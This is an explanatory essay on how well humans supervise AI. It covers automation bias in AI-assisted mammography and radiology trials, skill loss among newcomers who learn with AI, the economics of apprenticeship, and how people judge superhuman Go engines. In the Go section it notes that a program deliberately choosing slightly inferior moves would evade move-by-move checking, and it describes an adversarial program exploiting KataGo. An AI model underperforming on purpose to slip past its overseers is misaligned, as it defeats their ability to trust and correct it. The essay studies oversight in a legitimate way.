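Highlighting the parts of an image that contributed to an AI's score may help radiologists catch its errors. In a simulation with six radiologists and 200 mammograms, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* found automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made the AI's answer discordant. Highlighting the relevant areas cut this to about 17%, though six readers are too few to settle whether it helps. Pesapane warns that such highlighting shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong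 answer more convincing.

### What the reviewer adds

The contribution of a human reviewer comes down to a short formula. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI detects, and *h* the share that the reviewer detects among those the AI misses. Together they catch

*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

Suppose the AI detects 900 of 1,000 cancers, so *s* = 0.9. A reviewer with *h* = 0.8 catches 80 of the remaining 100, which raises the total to 0.98 and leaves 20 cancers missed. A reviewer with *h* = 0.2 catches 20, which raises the total to 0.92 and leaves 80 missed.

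The reviewer's average accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. Two hypothetical radiologists can have identical test scores and very different values of *h*:

| | Finds alone, of the 900 the AI catches | Finds alone, of the 100 it misses | Total alone | Total with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 720 | 80 | 800 | 980 |
| Radiologist B | 780 | 20 | 800 | 920 |

Radiologist B is good at finding the cancers that the AI already finds. A hospital that hired reviewers based on their overall detection rate would rate the two radiologists equally, although B lets four times as many cancers through. The table also assumes that both radiologists read as well with the AI as they do alone, which the experiment by Taib and colleagues gives good reason to doubt. With *s* = 0.9, the experiment's two values of *h*, 0.71 and 0.39, would leave 29 and 61 cancers undetected out of 1,000. These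 results are only a rough illustration, because the values of *h* are based on 14 cancers that the researchers picked.

A better AI can make the pair perform worse. If an upgrade raises *s* from 0.9 to 0.95 but readers become less careful and *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the total drops from 0.98 to 0.965. In this example, *h* has to stay above 0.6 for the upgrade to help.

The value of *s* also depends on which cancers one counts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial product on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next appointment, the figure was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. So the upgrade improved the product on cancers that screening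 had caught and not on those it had missed. (Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier image, so neither a person nor an AI could have found them there.)

The formula leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who called back every woman for more tests would have a perfect *h* of 1 but would be useless. Among 10,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, an AI with *s* = 0.9 misses four cancers. Raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.8 would catch two or three more of them. But if the reviewer did so by calling back one more healthy woman in every hundred, about 100 more women would have an unnecessary scare and further tests.

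It also assumes that the reviewer accepts every correct flag from the AI. If the reviewer accepts only a share *a* of them, the total becomes *as* + (1 − *s*)*h*. With *a* = 0.95, *s* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2, the total is 0.875, less than the 0.9 the AI would have caught alone.

### Errors too rare to expect

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how German radiologists who read screening mammograms go through hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, says about one in 250 women screened in North America has cancer. He told *Diagnostic Imaging* (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. They probably stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a cancer.

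Cancers that the AI misses are rarer still. If it detects 90% of cancers, a reader will see one that it missed about once every 2,500 examinations. At 300 examinations a week, that is one every eight weeks. If it detects 99%, the interval grows to about 19 months. During that time the reader sees thousands of examinations on which the AI overlooked nothing, and so reasonably gets into the habit of trusting it, but that habit makes the reader miss the cancer that the AI does overlook.

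Cancer would still be rare in the remaining examinations if the AI cleared the easy cases. Wolfe pointed out that removing half the examinations would only raise the share with cancer from 0.4% to 0.8%.

Readers also learn about their misses late or not at all, because an interval cancer may take up to two years to appear.

This makes it hard to know what *h* is in a real clinic. Two thirds of the cases in the experiment by Taib and colleagues were cancers, and readers who keep finding cancers stay alert for the next one, so *h* could be lower than 39% in daily work. But readers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on them, and they may be more careful when one does.

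### Radiologists who trust the AI too little

Deferring to an AI is only one way to use it badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They sometimes saw the X-ray alone and sometimes also saw an AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled judgement of five chest specialists. The paper first circulated in 2023 and its AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so the results are for an older and weaker system than hospitals can buy now.

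The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when it was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

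To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own observations. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* below *d*), which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

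Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's score were independent evidence, it would multiply those odds by 4. But the score is based largely on the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.5, which gives a chance of about 27%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent gets 50%. One who makes the same mistake but also gives the score only half its weight multiplies the odds by 2 and gets 33%.

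In this example the second mistake partly cancels the first, which fits the researchers' mathematical results. With automation neglect alone, AI help would still improve decisions, because people would move toward the right answer, but not far enough. Double counting can push them past it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training corrects these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its answer. Showing a radiologist the AI's prediction was rarely the best option. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human supervision, because no radiologist would review the cases that the AI decides.

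Radiologists seem to trust the AI too much in the mammography experiments and too little here. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Dratsch and colleagues showed readers a definite category and looked separately at the cases where it was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues showed a probability and estimated how much weight readers gave it across all cases. A radiologist can give generally good advice too little weight overall and still follow it in a case where it is wrong.

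Yu and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 of the same radiologists to see whether those who handle AI well can be identified in advance. As Agarwal and colleagues report, neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted whether they would gain or lose from the AI. This is consistent with the finding that experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions, because the net effect also includes the help that radiologists get from right ones. A senior radiologist, or one with excellent unaided scores, is therefore not automatically a good supervisor.

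AI can still help a whole group of radiologists find more cancers. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which it raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He thinks this result is the opposite of Taib and colleagues' because of who was reading with the AI. The formula gives a simpler explanation. A general radiologist who finds 70% of cancers alone will do better with an AI that finds 85%, even if they catch hardly any of the cancers it misses.

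### Consultants outside the AI's range

The same thing happens in office work. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes an experiment with 758 consultants. On 18 tasks chosen to suit the AI, consultants who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. The researchers also chose one complex business problem because it was beyond the AI's ability. On that problem, by Tsipursky's account, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than those without.

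The consultants wouldn't have lost professional skill during one experiment, and the comparison group had the same training, so the AI's answer must have led some of its users away from a solution they could otherwise have reached. One hand-picked problem can't show how often this happens at work. The consultants also used a model from 2023, and a current one would probably solve that problem. But newer systems have limits too, and their users have to notice when a task that looks like the previous 18 is beyond the system.

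### The MASAI screening trial

If readers overlook so many of an AI's misses, one might expect AI to harm breast screening. American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit that everyone had assumed.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of a modern AI system, had a better outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and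 one read the rest.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (the ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18). But the result met the trial's goal, which was to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

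The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the improvement a little. The published figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, yet interval cancers fell only from 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been detected within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and all of them raise the measured sensitivity.

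MASAI is strong evidence that this way of using AI is at least as safe as two readers without it. It is much weaker evidence that radiologists supervise the AI well, because it compared complete screening systems and its main results don't separate out *h*. If an AI found 75% of cancers and a reader caught only a fifth of the rest, together they would find 80%. The trial measured about that, so its result is compatible with rather poor supervision of a good AI. The design also relies more on the individual reader, because when the AI scores a cancer below 10, only one reader can find it instead of two.

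England began an even larger trial in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size should include enough cancers missed by the AI to estimate *h* in real screening, if its organisers record each reader's decision on those cases.

### More work for about as many radiologists

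In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals kept training them, and American residency positions in radiology grew by about a third between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The number of practising radiologists rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, but because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

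*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are imaging technologists, not the doctors who interpret the scans.

Radiologists' workload has reached historic highs, according to Gonzalez's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026). The commentary disputes an article by the economist David Cutler and others, who argued that declining use of imaging had let the United States meet demand without more radiologists. Their argument relied heavily on data from 2003 to 2016, but newer Medicare figures show large increases in CT and MRI scans. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation grew by 27% from 2023 to 2024, in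 a study of 2.9 million Medicare scans.

AI has relieved this pressure less than one might expect. Stanford's Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. Agarwal and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 4%.

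A heavy workload both helps and hinders supervision. Radiologists still interpret scans all day, so they get far more practice than a pilot who never navigates by radio beacon. But a long queue leaves them less time to question an AI that found nothing. Pesapane advises radiologists to notice when they are reading faster, because they can't feel automation bias the way they can feel fatigue.

Much of that practice now takes place with an AI's marks on the screen, and it is unclear whether practicing this way maintains the same skill. No published study appears to have tested radiologists or trainees without the AI after long use, and the results above are not evidence for or against long-term skill loss. In an editorial that accompanied the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asked researchers to examine how automation bias affects doctors who are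 still learning. The same experiment could also measure skill loss if the ten readers used the AI in their clinics for a year and then read a comparable set of cases without it.

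## How newcomers can fail to acquire the skill at all

A radiologist with 14 years' experience learned to read mammograms before today's AI systems existed. A trainee who starts now may see an AI's marks on the screen from the first week, and may never learn to read scans without it. Tests of experienced readers can't detect this problem, called never-skilling.

Early-career work is valuable for both what it produces and what it teaches (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026). A junior lawyer who reviews 300 ordinary contracts learns what an ordinary contract looks like, which makes odd clauses easier to spot later. If an AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm still gets its reviews, probably sooner, but the lawyer doesn't learn this. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that people who rely on AI in this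 way perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI".

Experienced professionals can also be newcomers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may know little about a particular condition. Programmers are in the same position whenever they start using an unfamiliar tool.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial that Anthropic supported. The 52 participants were professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read instructions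 and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions.

Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Participants had to explain the ideas behind Trio, read code and find errors, but they didn't have to write any code. The quiz therefore came closer to measuring the skills a supervisor needs than most studies of AI and learning do.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task,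 while nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. Some were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function that runs in the background without making the program wait for it. Someone who fixes that mistake has to work out how Trio handles background tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to compare question types, and the trial can't separate the effect of encountering errors from the other effects of using AI.

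The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to avoid AI used it anyway. The next group received stricter warnings, and about 25% still used it. A company that bans AI to give its juniors practice might have the same problem.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

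| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
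| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. Asking for explanations seems to have preserved learning without adding to it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

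This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial's main result, partly because the 86% comes from just two people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment justifies a causal interpretation of the average effect, but that the differences between ways of using AI are only descriptive. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and curious people may both ask more questions and score higher on quizzes.

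Some participants noticed that they had learned little. The AI group rated its own learning lower than the other group did, and a few people wrote that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They had little reason to do anything about it, because Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee.

### Fractions and reading after brief help

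Learners also miss practice if they give up sooner on hard problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on whether AI assistance causes this, with 1,222 people from an online research platform. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5, which had been given the answers, in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they were given three more problems to do alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

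Those figures exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that test by copying answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the unaided group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment screened people before they had access to AI, and the gap in solve rates shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the unaided group. The AI group also skipped more questions, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

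The second experiment also shows how much people's choices can distort comparisons like the one in Shen and Tamkin's table. Participants who had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the unaided group's 77%. They had received no more help than the unaided group, so they must have been more able or more motivated. (A short pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy questions.)

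These adults could already do fractions, and fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how. More likely, they had missed the practice that the others got from the earlier problems, or they no longer felt like trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder and asking for the next answer becomes more tempting. The experiments didn't test that explanation. They also measured performance right after participants lost access to the AI, when there was no penalty for skipping a question, so the effect may not last until the next day.

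### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any generative AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

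Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question on a five-question test. Only 68% of the students with access used AI, so the gain among those who did was probably closer to 10 points. A week later, the students who had been given access were still 5.1 points ahead. They also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without help, although access to AI had barely improved their essays in the first session.

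Contractor and Reyes classed about half of the AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group's test gains lasted the week. The second group wrote better first essays but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. Students chose how to use the AI here too. Stronger students also tended to gain more, so access to AI could widen the gap between learners.

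Some students with AI broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. They added in a March 2026 version of the paper that AI could still reduce learning overall if students mostly use it elsewhere to avoid thinking.

### Support agents when the AI goes down

The best workplace evidence is also fairly encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. During customer chats, an assistant based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. Agents two months into the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

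To find out whether agents had learned anything, the researchers looked at chats from when the AI software had crashed. These chats were 15% to 25% shorter than chats before the AI arrived. If agents had merely relied on the suggestions, the chats should have taken as long as before, or longer. Agents were barely faster if the outage came a month after they started using the AI, but clearly faster after three months. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely improved, which makes it less likely that they simply got better with time on the job.

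The estimates are noisy because outages were rare. They also look a little too good, because chats were only 10% to 15% shorter with the AI working, and it is odd that agents were even faster without it. Perhaps customers brought easier problems during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only the length of individual chats, so they can't show that agents working alone solved problems better.

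### Why some newcomers learned and others didn't

The AI took over different parts of the work in these studies. In the Trio trial, it removed many of the errors through which people would have learned the library. At Middlebury, it mostly saved students time on writing. They spent some of that time reading and looking things up, and the test covered what they had read. Support agents still had to hold the whole conversation. Even when the AI was working, it offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, and when agents used a suggestion, they saw how the customer reacted.

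The training newcomers would otherwise have had also matters. Before they had the AI, support agents got brief weekly coaching from managers, who often pointed out a weak performance number without explaining how to improve it. Frequent examples of good replies were probably more useful than this coaching. Good replies are also easy to learn from because their tone and wording are visible, whereas working code doesn't show which mistakes its author avoided.

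The participants' aims also differed. Shen and Tamkin's participants were trying to finish quickly, while the Middlebury students knew a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers.

Newcomers therefore seem to learn with AI if they still do the part of the work that teaches the skill they will need later. This explanation fits all the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classifies the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes as ones that randomise access to AI but let participants choose how to use it. A better test would have some people ask only for explanations and others only for finished answers. Experiments in school mathematics and chess training have similarly varied the kind of help the AI gives.

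### Who pays for training

Even if employers knew that their juniors were learning less, they might not pay to fix it. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the person once they are trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get round this by having juniors do work that earns the firm money while they learn. A law firm can bill a client $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, which covers the cost of training. But clients won't pay that much for work an AI does in minutes.

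*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. An apprentice has no money to pay for lessons and can't credibly promise to pay later. The expert therefore teaches gradually, and in return the apprentice works for less than the value of what they produce. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two opposing effects of AI on this exchange. AI does the simple work for almost nothing, so an apprentice must know more before being useful. But it also makes a fully trained person more productive, which gives the apprentice more to learn and the expert more to sell.

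The outcome depends on the ratio between what a fully trained person produces with AI and what the AI produces alone. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. (In a later version, Garicano and Rayo replace the AI's output with that of a novice who knows just enough to beat it.)

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Let a fully trained person produce 1 unit a year, and let *r* be the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future. An apprentice who can produce *x*(*t*) a year at time *t* could leave and earn that much from then on, which is worth *x*(*t*)/*r*. Staying unpaid until training ends at time *T*, then earning 1 a year, is worth *e*^(−*r*(*T*−*t*))/*r*. To keep the apprentice, the expert can't let *x*(*t*) rise above *e*^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)). At that limit,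 the apprentice's work is worth this much to the expert over the whole period:

∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*rt*) · *e*^(−*r*(*T*−*t*)) d*t* = *T* · *e*^(−*rT*).

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The apprentice then starts at *x*(0) = 1/*e*, so the expert does best by teaching enough on the first day to make the apprentice about 37% as productive as a trained person.

If the AI alone produces less than 37% of what a trained person does, it replaces none of the work the apprentice was going to do, and the apprentice can still exchange labour for training. If it produces 50%, the expert has to teach the apprentice up to that level before getting anything back, and has less knowledge left to exchange for labour. Training then lasts only 69% (ln 2) as long as before. As the AI's output approaches the trained person's, the training period shrinks towards zero, and at some point the apprentice's work during it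 no longer covers the expert's other costs.

Training would then need another source of funding. Kellogg Insight mentions agreements to work for lower pay after training, government grants or loans, and universities that bring students to a higher level before they start work. In each case, the learner or the public would pay for training that the apprentice's own work used to cover.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that society could lose expertise even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. In this model, novices pick up practical know-how from the expert they work beside. They all want to work for the best experts, but they can't pay for a place, so they can offer only their labour. If AI does part of that work, each leading expert takes on fewer novices. The other novices learn from weaker experts and later pass on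 weaker skills.

In the basic version, output grows by a factor of *ℓ*^*θ* each generation, where *ℓ* is the number of novices per active expert and *θ* measures how far the best experts stand out from the rest. If *θ* is 0.5 and automation reduces *ℓ* from 4 to 3, growth falls from a factor of 2 per generation to about 1.73. Output still jumps when experts adopt the technology, so adopting it looks good at first.

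AI could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating chores that never taught novices anything also does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence points towards displacement, because junior workers have fared relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to AI. But that evidence doesn't show where those juniors went, and Ide's model depends on who they learn from. There is better evidence that first jobs matter in general. For example, new economists who enter a weak academic job market start at lower-ranked institutions, and this has lasting effects on their research output.

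### How slowly a profession shrinks

A shortage of newcomers takes a long time to show. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, spread evenly by age. About 33 retire each year and 33 join. If only half as many join, the profession shrinks by about 17 people a year.

| Years after entry halves | Experts | Average experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 15 years |
| 1 | 983 | 15.2 years |
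| 10 | 833 | 17 years |
| 30 | 500 | 15 years |

A loss of 1.7% in the first year is easy to miss, and average experience rises for a while because there are fewer beginners. After ten years, an employer could conclude from the figures that its staff were more expert than ever.

Recovery would also be slow. If entry returned to normal after ten years, the profession would stay at 833 people for another 20 years, because each year's 33 newcomers would only replace the 33 people retiring from the older, larger intakes. It would reach 1,000 again in year 40.

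These figures assume that the missing newcomers were never hired. If the profession hires as many people as before but half of them never acquire the skill, it will still have 1,000 staff after 30 years. Only 500 of them will be experts, and the shortage won't be visible in staff numbers.

### The next generation of programmers

Programmers at AI companies already hand over to AI much of the work that used to train juniors. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and they increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. These figures don't show whether the engineers could still find errors in the code without help, or what new recruits have learned.

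We can reasonably infer from Shen and Tamkin's trial that new engineers who work this way get less practice at diagnosing errors. But this extends a result from one hour with a chat assistant to a whole career with AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user. A new engineer, though, has months to learn the company's code and much better reasons to learn than a trial participant paid a flat fee.

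In the staff interviews behind Anthropic's "paradox of supervision", one engineer thought that juniors learn faster by asking Claude instead of colleagues. That may be true of anything Claude can explain, but if Ide's model is right, a junior who stops asking a senior colleague also stops picking up what that colleague knows but has never written down. The interviews can't settle this because they didn't test anyone's unaided skill. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants who lost their software, told Lenharo that the next generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well if they lack hands-on experience, but that forecast can't settle the question either.

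The number of people starting to learn is also falling. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the data don't include students' reasons. The field had also been growing unusually fast, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

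If entry to the hypothetical profession of 1,000 fell by 18% and stayed at that level, 940 experts would be left after ten years and 820 after thirty, a much smaller loss than if entry halved. But most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 won't look for work until 2030, so employers wouldn't notice a shortage of junior programmers until then, or a shortage of senior ones until years later.

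## How well people judge work they could not have produced

Even if pilots kept practising, radiologists stayed alert and every trainee learned to work alone, so that supervisors kept all their skill, they would still be checking machines that are better than they are, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Chess and Go are good places to test her claim, because ratings show how far ahead the machine is and people can often work out afterwards who was right about a move.

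### What an 800-point gap means

An 800-point Elo gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101, or about 1%, with a draw counting as half a win. Over 100 games, that means about one win or two draws, and the rest losses. Another 400 points makes the odds ten times worse.

Someone who almost never wins can still be right about most individual moves, because one bad move can lose a whole game. In a crude model where the weaker player finds a good enough move nine times out of ten and the opponent punishes every failure, the weaker player's chance of getting through 40 moves is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

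That isn't enough for a supervisor with a veto, who changes the outcome only by disagreeing with the machine. Let *p* be the share of decisions the supervisor would get right alone and *q* the share the machine gets right, and suppose they make their mistakes independently. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the supervisor is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.99, the supervisor is right in about 8% of disagreements, or one in twelve. A supervisor who always insisted on their own answer would lower accuracy from 99% to 90%. To be useful, they have to know which disagreements to insist on.

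### Following a refutation

One way to settle a disagreement about a chess move is to look at a refutation, a set of replies that shows why the move fails. Following a refutation takes much less skill than finding one. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, and a critic can prove a move wrong with three replies, with the opponent moving twice between them. Someone searching blindly for the proof would face 30⁵ sequences, about 24 million. Someone who has the critic's replies only needs to try the opponent's options, which makes 30², or 900, sequences. Strong players dismiss most moves at a glance, so nobody really searches like this, but the difference explains how a club player can follow a grandmaster's refutation without being able to find it. Computer-checked proofs and debate between AI systems both use this difference.

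A sequence of moves helps a weaker chess player only if it ends in something the player recognises, such as checkmate or a lost queen. Many sequences end in a position where one side is slightly better for reasons that would take another hour to explain, so the weaker player has to trust someone else's judgement.

### Where KataGo is ahead

In Go, the machine's advantage seems to lie in judging positions. In an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse discussed Shin Jinseo's 2–1 handicap win over KataGo. He thought Shin had calculated sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in all three games, but had judged the resulting positions worse. A player may see that one plan leaves him nine points ahead and another eight, on two completely different boards. Morse doesn't think any human can reliably say which position is better, whereas KataGo's neural network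 is very good at it.

This is one teacher's opinion, unsupported by measurement, but it fits the finding that professionals gained most from AI in the opening, where nobody can calculate to the end of the game. If Morse is right, people are further behind the machine in skills where a demonstration can't settle an argument than in those where it can.

The machine also gains its advantage in very small steps. Shin Jinseo lost only about 7 points of his head start over the whole third game. Morse could not find a move he would call incorrect, and he thought Shin gave up some of the points on purpose to keep the game simple. If Shin made 120 moves, he lost an average of about 0.06 points per move. A supervisor who compared any one of those moves with KataGo's choice would see almost nothing wrong, yet the total is close to the 7.5 points that Morse considers fair compensation for moving second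 in an even game. A program that deliberately chose slightly inferior moves would be just as hard to catch by checking one move at a time.

Top Go players can still find mistakes in KataGo's play. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin Jinseo has sometimes said that a move KataGo recommends is a mistake and that a different move is correct. Morse doesn't say whether anyone checked these claims, but they are plausible because people who ran KataGo at home with more computing time during the match sometimes got different moves from it.

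Morse also describes studying a game that KataGo had played against itself and wrongly concluding that it had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game still had the program's evaluations, which showed that KataGo had found the move but allowed it because that was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point. Morse learned that a veto would have been a mistake only because those records existed.

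Shin Jinseo also misread KataGo. He took its strange third move in the first game as a sign that it was trying to exploit him instead of playing its best moves, so he defended too much. According to Morse, the setting that makes KataGo play that way against weaker opponents was off.

The KataGo project's page on its opening books for tiny 7×7 boards describes positions that the program misjudged in live analysis. The algorithm that builds the books, rather than a human, caught and corrected these errors by systematically exploring further moves.

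### A gross error that amateurs could understand

KataGo's best-known weakness is much cruder. It tends to rate ring-shaped groups as safe when the opponent can capture them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained to beat KataGo, which it did by exploiting this weakness instead of playing good Go. The researchers show how on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. More computing power did not fix the problem, since the attacking program could still win when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go player, learned to use the weakness without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

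A program can be far stronger than any human on average and still make a mistake that an amateur understands once somebody points it out. Professionals had been studying with superhuman programs for five years before a program built for the purpose exposed the problem. The positions that reveal it probably almost never come up in normal games, so a supervisor who watched KataGo play thousands of such games would have had no reason to suspect it.

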